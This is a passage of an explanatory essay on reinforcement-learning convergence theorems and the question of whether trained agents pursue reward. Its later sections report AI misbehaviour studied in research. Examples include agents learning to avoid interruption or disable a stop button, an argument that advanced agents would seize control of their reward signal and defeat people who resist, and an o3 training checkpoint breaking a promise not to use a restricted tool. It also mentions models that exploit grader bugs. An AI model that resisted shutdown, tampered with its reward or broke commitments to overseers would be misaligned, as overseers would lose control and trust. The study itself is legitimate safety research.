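| 8 | −u | v |
| 7 | v | −u |
| 6 | 2u | 2u |

In version 1, the ordinary policy gradient always finds the action that pays 9. In version 2, it settled on the action that pays 8 in the experiment, although the weights can represent a policy that almost always chooses the best action. The results differ because only version 1 allows the scores to rank all four actions correctly. In version 2, ranking 9 above 8 requires a negative v, and ranking 7 above 6 requires a negative u, but if both are negative, the action that pays 7 scores higher than the one that pays 8. The natural policy gradient succeeds in both versions, but fails when the features of the two best actions in version 1 are swapped. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that,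 for one-state problems with suitable features, the ordinary method converges from sampled rewards at any constant learning rate.

Some recent theorems address language-model training. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, studied training on answers that a program marks right or wrong. They proved that the success rate on a problem approaches 100 percent if it starts above zero, the updates keep pointing in a useful direction and the step size shrinks along with the available improvement. If the steps are too large, the success rate can collapse to zero, and with a fixed learning rate it can stall below 100 percent. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) proves convergence for GRPO, assuming a smooth objective and gradient estimates with bounded variance. Suk and Duan point out that earlier proofs for language models mostly bound the size of the gradient,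 which is weaker than a guarantee about reward.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) goes further and gives what it describes as the first complete guarantee of near-optimal reward for an algorithm like the one used to train the Kimi models. The proof requires the algorithm to keep resetting the reference policy it measures changes against, as the Kimi developers do. The proof also replaces their optimizer with plain gradient descent and uses separate answers to estimate the average reward and the gradient.

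### Checking the assumptions against a training run

The settings in *Frontier Learning* (2026), which trains language models with GRPO, give a sense of scale. Its longer runs have 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight answers per problem. With base models, answers are at most 2,048 tokens long, so a run contains at most about 520 million token choices. The table compares a run of this kind with the assumptions of the Q-learning theorem and, in the last two rows, of the basic policy-gradient theorem:

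| Assumption | In language-model training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | The vocabulary and the length of answers are limited | Holds |
| A separate entry for every pair | All states share the network's weights | Fails |
| Infinite visitation | Under 10^9 choices, compared with 10^5000 states | Fails |
| Robbins-Monro step sizes | The run ends after finitely many steps | Fails |
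| Discounting or certain termination | The length limit ends every answer | Holds |
| Bounded, stationary rewards | True of a fixed checker, but not of a reward model that developers retrain during the run | Depends |
| Markov process | True if the state is the whole text, but not if tools or users have hidden information that matters | Depends |
| Contraction toward Q* | The update doesn't use that Bellman operator | No counterpart |
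| Greedy policy from a Q-table | The network gives action probabilities directly | No counterpart |
| Exact gradients | Training estimates them from sampled answers | Fails |
| Starts in every state | Answers start from prompts, not from every possible partial answer | Fails |

The training objective can change even when the checker is fixed. *Frontier Learning* selects problems by the model's current success rate, so training maximizes average reward over a set of problems that changes as the model improves. GRPO also learns nothing from a problem when all the sampled answers get the same score. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of eight answers includes a correct one less than 1 percent of the time.

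Exploration also often fades during training. *APPO* (2026) describes entropy collapse, in which a model's choices become nearly deterministic, as common in GRPO training on long chains of reasoning. *STARE* (2026) counteracts it by reweighting individual tokens in the update. In a run of 5,000 steps, this kept entropy near 0.3, and accuracy was highest at the end. If entropy is measured with natural logarithms, 0.3 means about 1.35 equally likely choices per token. Over 1,000 tokens, that leaves about 10^130 likely texts out of 10^5000 possible texts.

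## What does a converged table guarantee about behavior?

Even when all its assumptions hold, the Q-learning theorem only describes a table of numbers. Concluding anything about the agent's actions requires a further argument.

### From values to actions

Let e be the largest error in the table, a the best action in some state and b any other action there. The entry for a is at least Q*(s,a) − e, and the entry for b is at most Q*(s,b) + e. The table therefore ranks a above b whenever

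Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) > 2e

The difference between the best and second-best Q-values in a state is its action gap. Once every error is below half the smallest gap, the greedy policy is optimal. In the two-room example, room A has a gap of 18 − 17.2 = 0.8 and room B has only one action, so errors below 0.4 are enough. With errors of exactly 0.4, the entry for the door could be too low and the entry for work too high, and the two would tie at 17.6.

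A table that is not yet this accurate can still give a good policy. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that the greedy policy for a Q-table loses at most 2e/(1 − γ). But they warn that a policy can lose little value and still fail completely at a task. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, received after a delay of 50 steps. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is worth 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so an agent that never sets out loses only 0.005. Waiting one step before setting out loses a tenth of that, so the gap argument guarantees that the agent sets out only if the errors are below about 0.00026.

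The greedy policy's loss often falls faster than the errors in the table. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) reports an experiment with value iteration on a random walk with 500 states. By the time the largest error had fallen by a factor of 100, the greedy policy's average loss had fallen by a factor of about 5,000. With two actions and a largest error of e, the greedy policy can choose wrongly only in states where the gap between the actions' true values is at most 2e, and a single wrong choice there reduces the return by at most 2e. As e shrinks, mistakes become rarer and each one loses less return.

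*O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) uses a similar gap between policies for average-reward learning. After n updates of the whole table, the mean squared residual, which measures how far the table is from solving the optimality equation, is of order 1/n. A typical residual therefore shrinks like 1/√n, but the greedy policy's expected loss shrinks like 1/n. The mean squared error also limits the chance of a mistake. In the two-room example, if the largest error has a mean square of 0.01, the probability that it reaches 0.4 is at most 0.01/0.4², or about 6 percent.

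### Why there is still no date

With probability 1, the errors in the two-room table eventually fall below 0.4 and stay there, and from then on the greedy policy always takes the door. The theorem doesn't specify when this happens, and the agent can't determine it from its table, because it has neither the true values nor the gap.

A greedy policy that has not changed for a long time may still be wrong. Suppose one action always pays 1, another pays 1,100 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise 0, and both end the process. The second action is better, with a value of 1.1. With step sizes of 1/n, its table entry has a 37 percent chance of still being 0 after 1,000 tries. The typical error in that entry takes about 120,000 tries to fall to 0.1, the difference between the two actions' values. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* reports a simulation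 in which the table was still not close to its limit after 20,000 updates with one step-size schedule that guarantees eventual convergence.

### Ties

If several actions tie for best, the relevant gap is between their value and that of the best remaining action. Once the errors are below half of that gap, the greedy policy chooses only among the tied actions, but it may never settle on one. Suppose two actions each end the process and give a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and an agent alternates between them and averages the rewards from each. Both averages tend to 1, but the difference between the two totals is a random walk, which changes sign infinitely often with probability 1, so the greedy action keeps changing.

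This switching costs no reward when γ is below 1. If an agent takes only optimal actions for n steps, its expected discounted reward over those steps is

V*(s) − γⁿ × (expected V* of the state it reaches)

When γ < 1, the second term tends to 0 no matter which optimal actions the agent chooses. It may not tend to 0 when γ = 1, so an agent that can always wait may never reach its target.

For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the probability of every strictly suboptimal action tends to 0, even when several actions tie for best. The policy itself converges if each state has a single best action. Ties may still matter to people when the reward leaves out something they care about. If two routes earn a robot the same reward and one crosses a flower bed, the theorem gives no reason to expect the robot to avoid the flower bed.

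### What the theorem leaves open

An agent can behave terribly during learning even if its table converges. Suppose room A has a third action that gives a reward of −100 and leaves the agent where it is. The theorem applies only if the agent takes this action infinitely often. If 10 percent of its choices are random, it takes the action about 33,000 times in a million visits to A. Singh and colleagues write that the limit of the table "provides no useful guidance for selecting actions during learning".

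An agent that keeps exploring keeps making mistakes after its table has become accurate. In a corridor of 50 steps where one of two actions leads forward and the other ends the attempt, the greedy policy always reaches the end. An agent that instead chooses at random on 10 percent of steps takes the right action with probability 0.95 at each step, so it reaches the end in only about 8 percent of attempts. Nanda and Chen therefore prove separate bounds for the error in the table and for the shortfall of the policy the agent follows.

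The guarantee also fails if the environment changes. If someone locks the door in room A after learning has stopped, the greedy policy still selects the door and earns nothing, although working would be worth 10.

A high average reward also doesn't imply low risk. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 10, while another gives 20 with probability 0.99 and −800 with probability 0.01. The second action's average is 11.8, so Q-learning converges to a table that gives it the higher value, and the greedy policy always takes it. A designer can increase the penalty for large losses or set a separate limit on them. Belomestny and colleagues describe the second approach as a constrained MDP, where the goal is to maximize one expected return while keeping others above set levels. If the designer allows the large loss with a probability of at most 0.5 percent, the best policy takes the risky action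 half the time, for an average of 10.9.

An optimal policy can defeat the purpose of the reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions an agent by Murphy that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. If losing gives a reward of −1 and all other rewards are 0, pausing forever is optimal, and Q-learning would converge to a table that reflects this. The theorem applies whether or not the optimal policy does what the designer intended, because the designer's intent is represented only by the reward.

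### When behavior and performance settle at different times

Practitioners often say that an agent has converged when its reward curve levels off. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from convergence in behavior. The paper studies agents with finite memory and defines an agent's internal state as everything it stores, including its table and step size. An agent's behavior has converged when the number of internal states needed to reproduce its future behavior can no longer decrease. Its performance has converged when its expected future reward changes only if its internal state changes.

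In an MDP, an agent that settles on a fixed policy converges in both senses. Elsewhere, the two can happen at different times, as two of their examples show:

- An agent always takes the same action. The reward is 0 for the first ten steps and 1 afterwards. Its behavior has converged from the start, but its performance changes at step 10.
- The reward is always 0. An agent alternates between two actions for ten steps, then keeps to one. Its performance has converged from the start, but its behavior settles only at step 10.

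(The paper swaps the labels of the two times in the first example, but the pair still proves the claim.)

An agent can still be changing when its reward curve is flat, and a fixed policy can give varying results if the environment changes.

Abel and colleagues call it an open question whether Q-learning with finitely many internal states can converge in the sense of Watkins and Dayan, because such an agent can't store an endless series of shrinking step sizes. Rounding also prevents very small updates from changing the table. In the standard 64-bit format, neighboring numbers near 20 are about 3.6 × 10^−15 apart, so an entry of that size stops changing once its updates are much smaller than that gap.

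### Interrupting an agent while it learns

The convergence theorem has a direct use in safety research. An operator may need to stop a robot before it causes harm. If the robot's learning algorithm treats interruptions as part of the task, the robot may learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong asked which algorithms don't lead to this behavior. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presented their work as a new approach to corrigibility, which means designing agents that don't resist correction.

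They model an interruption as a temporary change of policy, in which the operator makes the agent take certain actions. To see the effect, add an "idle" action to room B that pays 0 and leaves the agent there. At each step in B, the operator forces the agent to idle with probability θ. SARSA, which updates toward the action the agent actually takes next, learns these values once exploration has faded:

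| θ | SARSA: door | SARSA: work in A | SARSA's greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 17.2 | Door |
| 0.25 | 13.5 | 13.15 | Door |
| 0.5 | 9 | 10 | Work |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 10 | Work |

When θ exceeds about 0.44, SARSA learns to stay out of the room where the operator interrupts it. Q-learning's values remain 18 and 17.2 in every row because its sample for the door uses the highest entry in room B, regardless of what the operator then makes the agent do.

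The proof for Q-learning follows from the convergence theorem. Interruptions change only the behavior policy, and the theorem allows any behavior policy that tries every state-action pair infinitely often, so the table still converges to Q*. If the agent's own policy becomes greedy in the limit, it approaches the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted the agent again. Orseau and Armstrong also fix SARSA by drawing the next action in its update from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced action.

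Frequent interruptions reduce exploration. The definition of safe interruptibility lets θ rise toward 1, so the exploration rate must fall slowly enough to compensate. For example, at the nth visit to a state, the agent can take a random action with probability c/√n, with θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The probability of an uninterrupted random action is then at least cc′/n, and these probabilities have an infinite sum. With the usual exploration rate of c/n and the same θ, they could fall like 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum, and the agent might stop trying some actions.

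The result also depends on the other assumptions of the Q-learning theorem: a finite MDP with fixed rewards and transition probabilities, γ below 1, bounded rewards, a separate table entry for each state-action pair and Robbins-Monro step sizes. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the MDP is communicating. The two-room MDP is not, so someone again has to return the agent to A.

The interruption must also work by changing the agent's actions. Suppose the operator lets the agent work in B but cancels its reward with probability θ. The interruption is now part of the environment, and Q-learning's entry for the door falls to 18 × (1 − θ), just as SARSA's did. Orseau and Armstrong describe a similar problem with a warehouse robot. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, which changes the task and gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. They propose having the robot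 itself temporarily follow a different policy.

Even a safely interruptible agent may disable its stop button. Q* assigns the same value to a state whether or not the button works, so if disabling it doesn't affect how much reward the agent can earn, the greedy policy may either disable it or leave it alone. Q-learning learns to leave the button alone if disabling it wastes a step that could have earned reward, and learns to disable it if doing so brings reward for some other reason.

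Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of the result for an ideal agent that learns in any deterministic environment a computer can simulate. They leave open whether designers can easily make policy-search methods, such as those used to train language models, safely interruptible.

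## Do the proofs show that a trained agent pursues reward?

The convergence theorems are about value estimates and the actions chosen from them. People who say that an agent pursues reward usually mean that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward, so it would act differently if it expected the reward elsewhere. The theorems don't cover such expectations, and an agent that has them can share an optimal policy with one that doesn't.

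### Three agents with the same policy

Consider three agents that all take the door in room A and work in room B:

- The first looks up its actions in a finished Q-table, which lists 18 for the door and 17.2 for work.
- The second has a model of the rooms and their rewards. It calculates the discounted reward of each plan and follows the best one.
- The third rates being in room B at 1 and being anywhere else at 0, and takes the shortest way there. It has no representation of reward.

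The three agents behave identically in these rooms. Suppose that learning has stopped and someone rebuilds the environment so that the door leads to a new room C and a new window leads to room B. Neither room gives any reward. The second agent's model and the third agent's map include the changes. Back in room A, the first agent takes the door because its table hasn't changed. The second stays in A and works, which is worth 10, and the third climbs through the window to B.

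If learning continued, Q-learning would correct the first agent. With a step size of 0.5 and entries of 0 for room C, one trip through the door would lower the door's entry from 18 to 9, so the agent would work once someone returned it to A. But the first agent would change because it failed to receive a reward, whereas the second changed because it expected one.

Trained networks raise the same problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies such cases using more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 unfamiliar environments. It finds that salient features were one influence on what the agents pursued in those environments.

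### Turner's argument

The best-known argument against expecting agents to pursue reward is in Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. Under this definition, the agent need not represent reward internally.

Even a lookup table can be a reward optimizer by this definition. In the tampering version of the two rooms, the greedy policy for Q* abandons the task to take control of the reward signal if doing so yields enough reward. The policy that the theorem guarantees is therefore a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, but Turner disputes that the theorem applies to real agents.

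The argument is that reward, during training, strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot's computations at the time concern trash and cans, so the reward strengthens those. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no reason to press it, because training has not strengthened any computations aimed at getting the button pressed.

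Turner also answers the objection that training selects for agents that get reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal.

Turner uses the drug example to argue that real agents don't meet the convergence theorems' conditions. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding. Value iteration passes its high value back from state to state until the greedy policy travels there to take it. If people learned like this, their learning algorithm could force them to become addicts. Turner argues that it can't, because capable agents won't explore as the theorems require. An agent that tried every action even once would soon kill itself. Capable agents also won't explore tampering with their reward, so Turner concludes that the theorems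 don't apply to them "even in spirit".

Turner is right that infinite visitation is unrealistic for an agent that can die. But the example switches algorithms. Value iteration needs no trials, so if its model includes the drug's reward, it plans the journey even though nobody has tried the drug. With a journey of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, discounting also divides the drug's reward by about 23,000.

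An agent that won't try everything may still try tampering with its reward. It is unlikely to come across a drug on another continent by chance, but a bug in the scoring code of a programming task may be easy to find, and METR found models exploiting such bugs. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can predict what pressing the button would do to it.

In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a learned model. That excludes value iteration and Q-learning, which the classical theorems cover. The essay had already made an exception for AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes reward by definition. It also said that trained agents would probably value reward to some extent, though not as their main motive.

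### When reward and task come apart

In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor the reward-seeking policy. He added that limited exploration wouldn't prevent this unless reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

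Suppose a grader misjudges one answer in 20. A policy that always answers correctly scores 95 percent, while one that always gives the answer the grader will accept scores 100 percent. Christiano's argument works here if the model can predict the grader's mistakes and sometimes acts on its predictions during training. A weaker model that tries to anticipate the grader and guesses wrong one time in 10 scores 90 percent, so training favors answering correctly. The argument is therefore stronger for more capable models.

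Steve Byrnes suggested weakening Turner's claim to say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. If reward and task completion occur together in the first examples, an agent may come to value the task, the reward or both. An agent that values the task and understands its situation may avoid cases where the two differ, much as a person may refuse an addictive drug so as not to become addicted.

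This requires some control over exploration. Whatever an ε-greedy agent values, it sometimes takes the action it would rather avoid, unless it stays away from the state where that action is available. A language model has even less control if its developers choose all of its training problems.

Lukas Finnveden questioned whether the exceptions could be avoided. He found Byrnes's account plausible if reward and task almost always agree and differ only in extreme cases, such as when an agent takes control of its reward signal. But he objected that if human raters judge the answers, an agent can do slightly better on almost every task by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes replied that other forces, such as regularization, could still favor a policy that earns slightly less reward. Finnveden's objection is stronger when the reward is a person's opinion than when a reliable program checks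 the answers.

Richard Ngo distinguished the learning algorithm's target from the target of the policy it produces, a distinction that fits the proofs well. Q-learning moves its table toward Q*, so the algorithm has a target, but the three agents show that this doesn't determine what the resulting policy aims at. Ngo agreed with Byrnes that an agent may learn goals other than reward before training converges. He also thought that agents that learn to value reward as a means to other things might plausibly come to value it for its own sake.

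### Does an agent have to try an action first?

In an example of Turner's, an agent has always received a reward of 1 for getting raspberries, and a maze now leads to a blueberry that would give 100. Turner argued that an agent that understood its own training could avoid the maze because it would foresee that the reward would train it to prefer blueberries. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict the effects of its training could also predict the reward, and would get the blueberry.

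Whether it does so depends on how it uses its predictions. Suppose the maze takes ten steps, a raspberry is available at once, the agent can have only one of them and γ is 0.9:

| Agent | Rating of the maze | Rating of the raspberry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Q-table with no experience of the maze | 0 | 1 | Raspberry |
| A planner that adds up predicted rewards | 100 × 0.9^10 ≈ 35 | 1 | Blueberry |
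| A planner that counts raspberries | 0 | 1 | Raspberry |

The second agent pursues a reward it has never received, so an agent can pursue a reward without having tried the action that leads to it. It needs a model that predicts the reward correctly, and it needs to rank its plans by predicted reward. The third agent may predict the blueberry's reward equally well, but the prediction doesn't affect its choice.

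Cannell expected EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, to get the blueberry. This is reasonable because the program's designers built it to plan for predicted reward. A network trained by policy gradients has no such built-in rule. It may learn to predict reward without learning to choose actions based on those predictions, so its ability to predict reward doesn't settle whether it pursues reward.

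### The case for expecting intervention

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that sufficiently advanced agents would probably take control of their reward. The argument doesn't rely on the convergence theorems. In its example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and its experience fits both hypotheses. The agent can find out which is true by holding a different number in front of the camera.

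In the two-room example, suppose the agent could stop work and cover the camera, which takes one step without reward. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent then gets 2 per step forever, so covering the camera is worth 18. If the hypothesis is false, the agent gets nothing on the next step either and then returns to work, so covering the camera is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Working throughout is worth 10. Covering the camera therefore has the higher expected value if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 19 percent, or about 2 percent at γ = 0.99.

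Cohen, Hutter and Osborne state six assumptions, which amount to the following:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning more.
- It has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended.
- Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
- With a rich enough set of actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
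- It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, in any contest that it is possible to win.

None of these assumptions requires the agent to have tried tampering before, so Turner's point about exploration doesn't refute the argument. In a later comment, Turner described the paper as a very strong version of the view that policies maximize reward because that is the purpose of reinforcement learning. The main disagreement is over the second assumption, which describes an agent that weighs costs and benefits in terms of reward, like the second of the three agents. If training produces something closer to the third, the agent may understand that covering the camera would raise its reward and still have no reason to do it.

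### Changing what a model expects

The three agents suggest an experiment in which we change what an agent believes about its reward and see whether its behavior changes. Højmark and colleagues did this with language models. They measure reward-seeking by how strongly a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards.

They didn't simply state the grader's preference in a prompt, because the model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. Instead, they trained two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set of documents, the grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. The second set reverses the preferences. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

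grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy does)

where the grader prefers the style in the first copy's documents. Naming a rival authority helps rule out the explanation that the model infers from the grader's preference what the user wants.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that the later models had merely become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

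In another test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete its task without the tool. The documents stated either that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
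|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about as often without the documents as with documents that favored task completion. When the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, the model usually kept its promise and left the task undone. This is close to the choice in Turner's definition, which is reward without task completion. However, Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent in general.

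The documents changed the model's behavior even though it had never received a reward under the preferences they described. A belief about the grader could therefore affect the model's choice of action before the model had tried that action and been rewarded for it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to favor the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each model's favored authority. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. For one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose far less, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned cheating less thoroughly.

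These experiments are better evidence about aims than a high score, which all three agents in the two rooms would get. But they don't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and say a model may seek reward in some contexts and not in others. The experiments also didn't test whether the model would take control of its reward signal if it could.

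The effect may also depend on the model. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect didn't appear. Both results may be correct, since the models and their training differ. If so, this kind of training can make a model more sensitive to its grader but doesn't always.

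### What training selects along the way

The convergence theorems describe a limit that no real training run reaches. To explain why reward-seeking grew in one run and not in another, we need an account of how the model changes during training. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) propose one, called trait selection decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare and test them. A trait can be any measurable property of a model's outputs, such as reasoning about the grader.

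A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a policy with finitely many possible outputs, the basic idea takes only a few lines. Let π(a) be the probability of output a, let s(a) be 1 if the output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(a) be the factor by which an update multiplies π(a). The new probabilities still add up to 1, so w averages 1 under π, and

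change in the trait's frequency = Σ π(a) w(a) s(a) − Σ π(a) s(a) = Cov(w, s)

A trait therefore spreads when the outputs that have it gain probability more than average, whether or not the trait caused their reward. For example, suppose a model has three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Mentions the grader | Probability before | Factor w | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
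| 2 | 1 | No | 0.40 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0 | No | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Mentioning the grader becomes more common, although it earns no extra reward. If later updates also multiply the first two answers by equal factors, the third answer disappears and the model ends up mentioning the grader 20 percent of the time. Any mixture of the first two answers is optimal, so a theorem about the optimal reward can't predict this figure, which depends on the starting probabilities and the update rule. *Trait Hitchhiking* tested the Price equation on a small tabular policy trained with GRPO, in which a trait was correlated with action quality but didn't affect the reward. The equation tracked the trait's rise or fall very closely.

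The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to a full training run. It predicts how a behavior will change from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. If π is now the share of answers that show the behavior, and g is its advantage in reward, measured in standard deviations, then

rate of change of ln(π/(1 − π)) ≈ 2cgπ(1 − π)

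where c is a constant for the training method, which the developers fitted to a single run. The factor π(1 − π) makes rare behaviors grow slowly. If g stays fixed, a behavior that starts in 1 of 1,000 answers takes about nine times as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts in 1 of 100. A behavior that never occurs doesn't grow at all. This supports part of Turner's point about exploration, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a related argument that exploration determines which motivations the reward ever gets to evaluate.

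Varied training may make reward-seeking common even if it starts out rare. Suppose each round in an environment multiplies the weight of every strategy that works there by 1.01, and training spends ten rounds in each of 100 environments. The weight of a trick that works in only one environment grows 1.1-fold, while the weight of a strategy that works in all of them, such as finding out what the grader rewards, grows about 21,000-fold. Similarly, in a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant however unlikely it is at the start. Van der Weij and colleagues also predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. Turner raised this possibility in 2022 but noted that varied training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks.

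Motives other than pursuing reward can also lead an agent to do well everywhere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that training would favor equally, including reward-seeking. It adds that these motives may not arise at all, especially if developers use inoculation prompting, in which training prompts explicitly allow the behavior that a flawed grader rewards. A model that intends to follow its instructions can then get nearly as much reward as one that seeks it.
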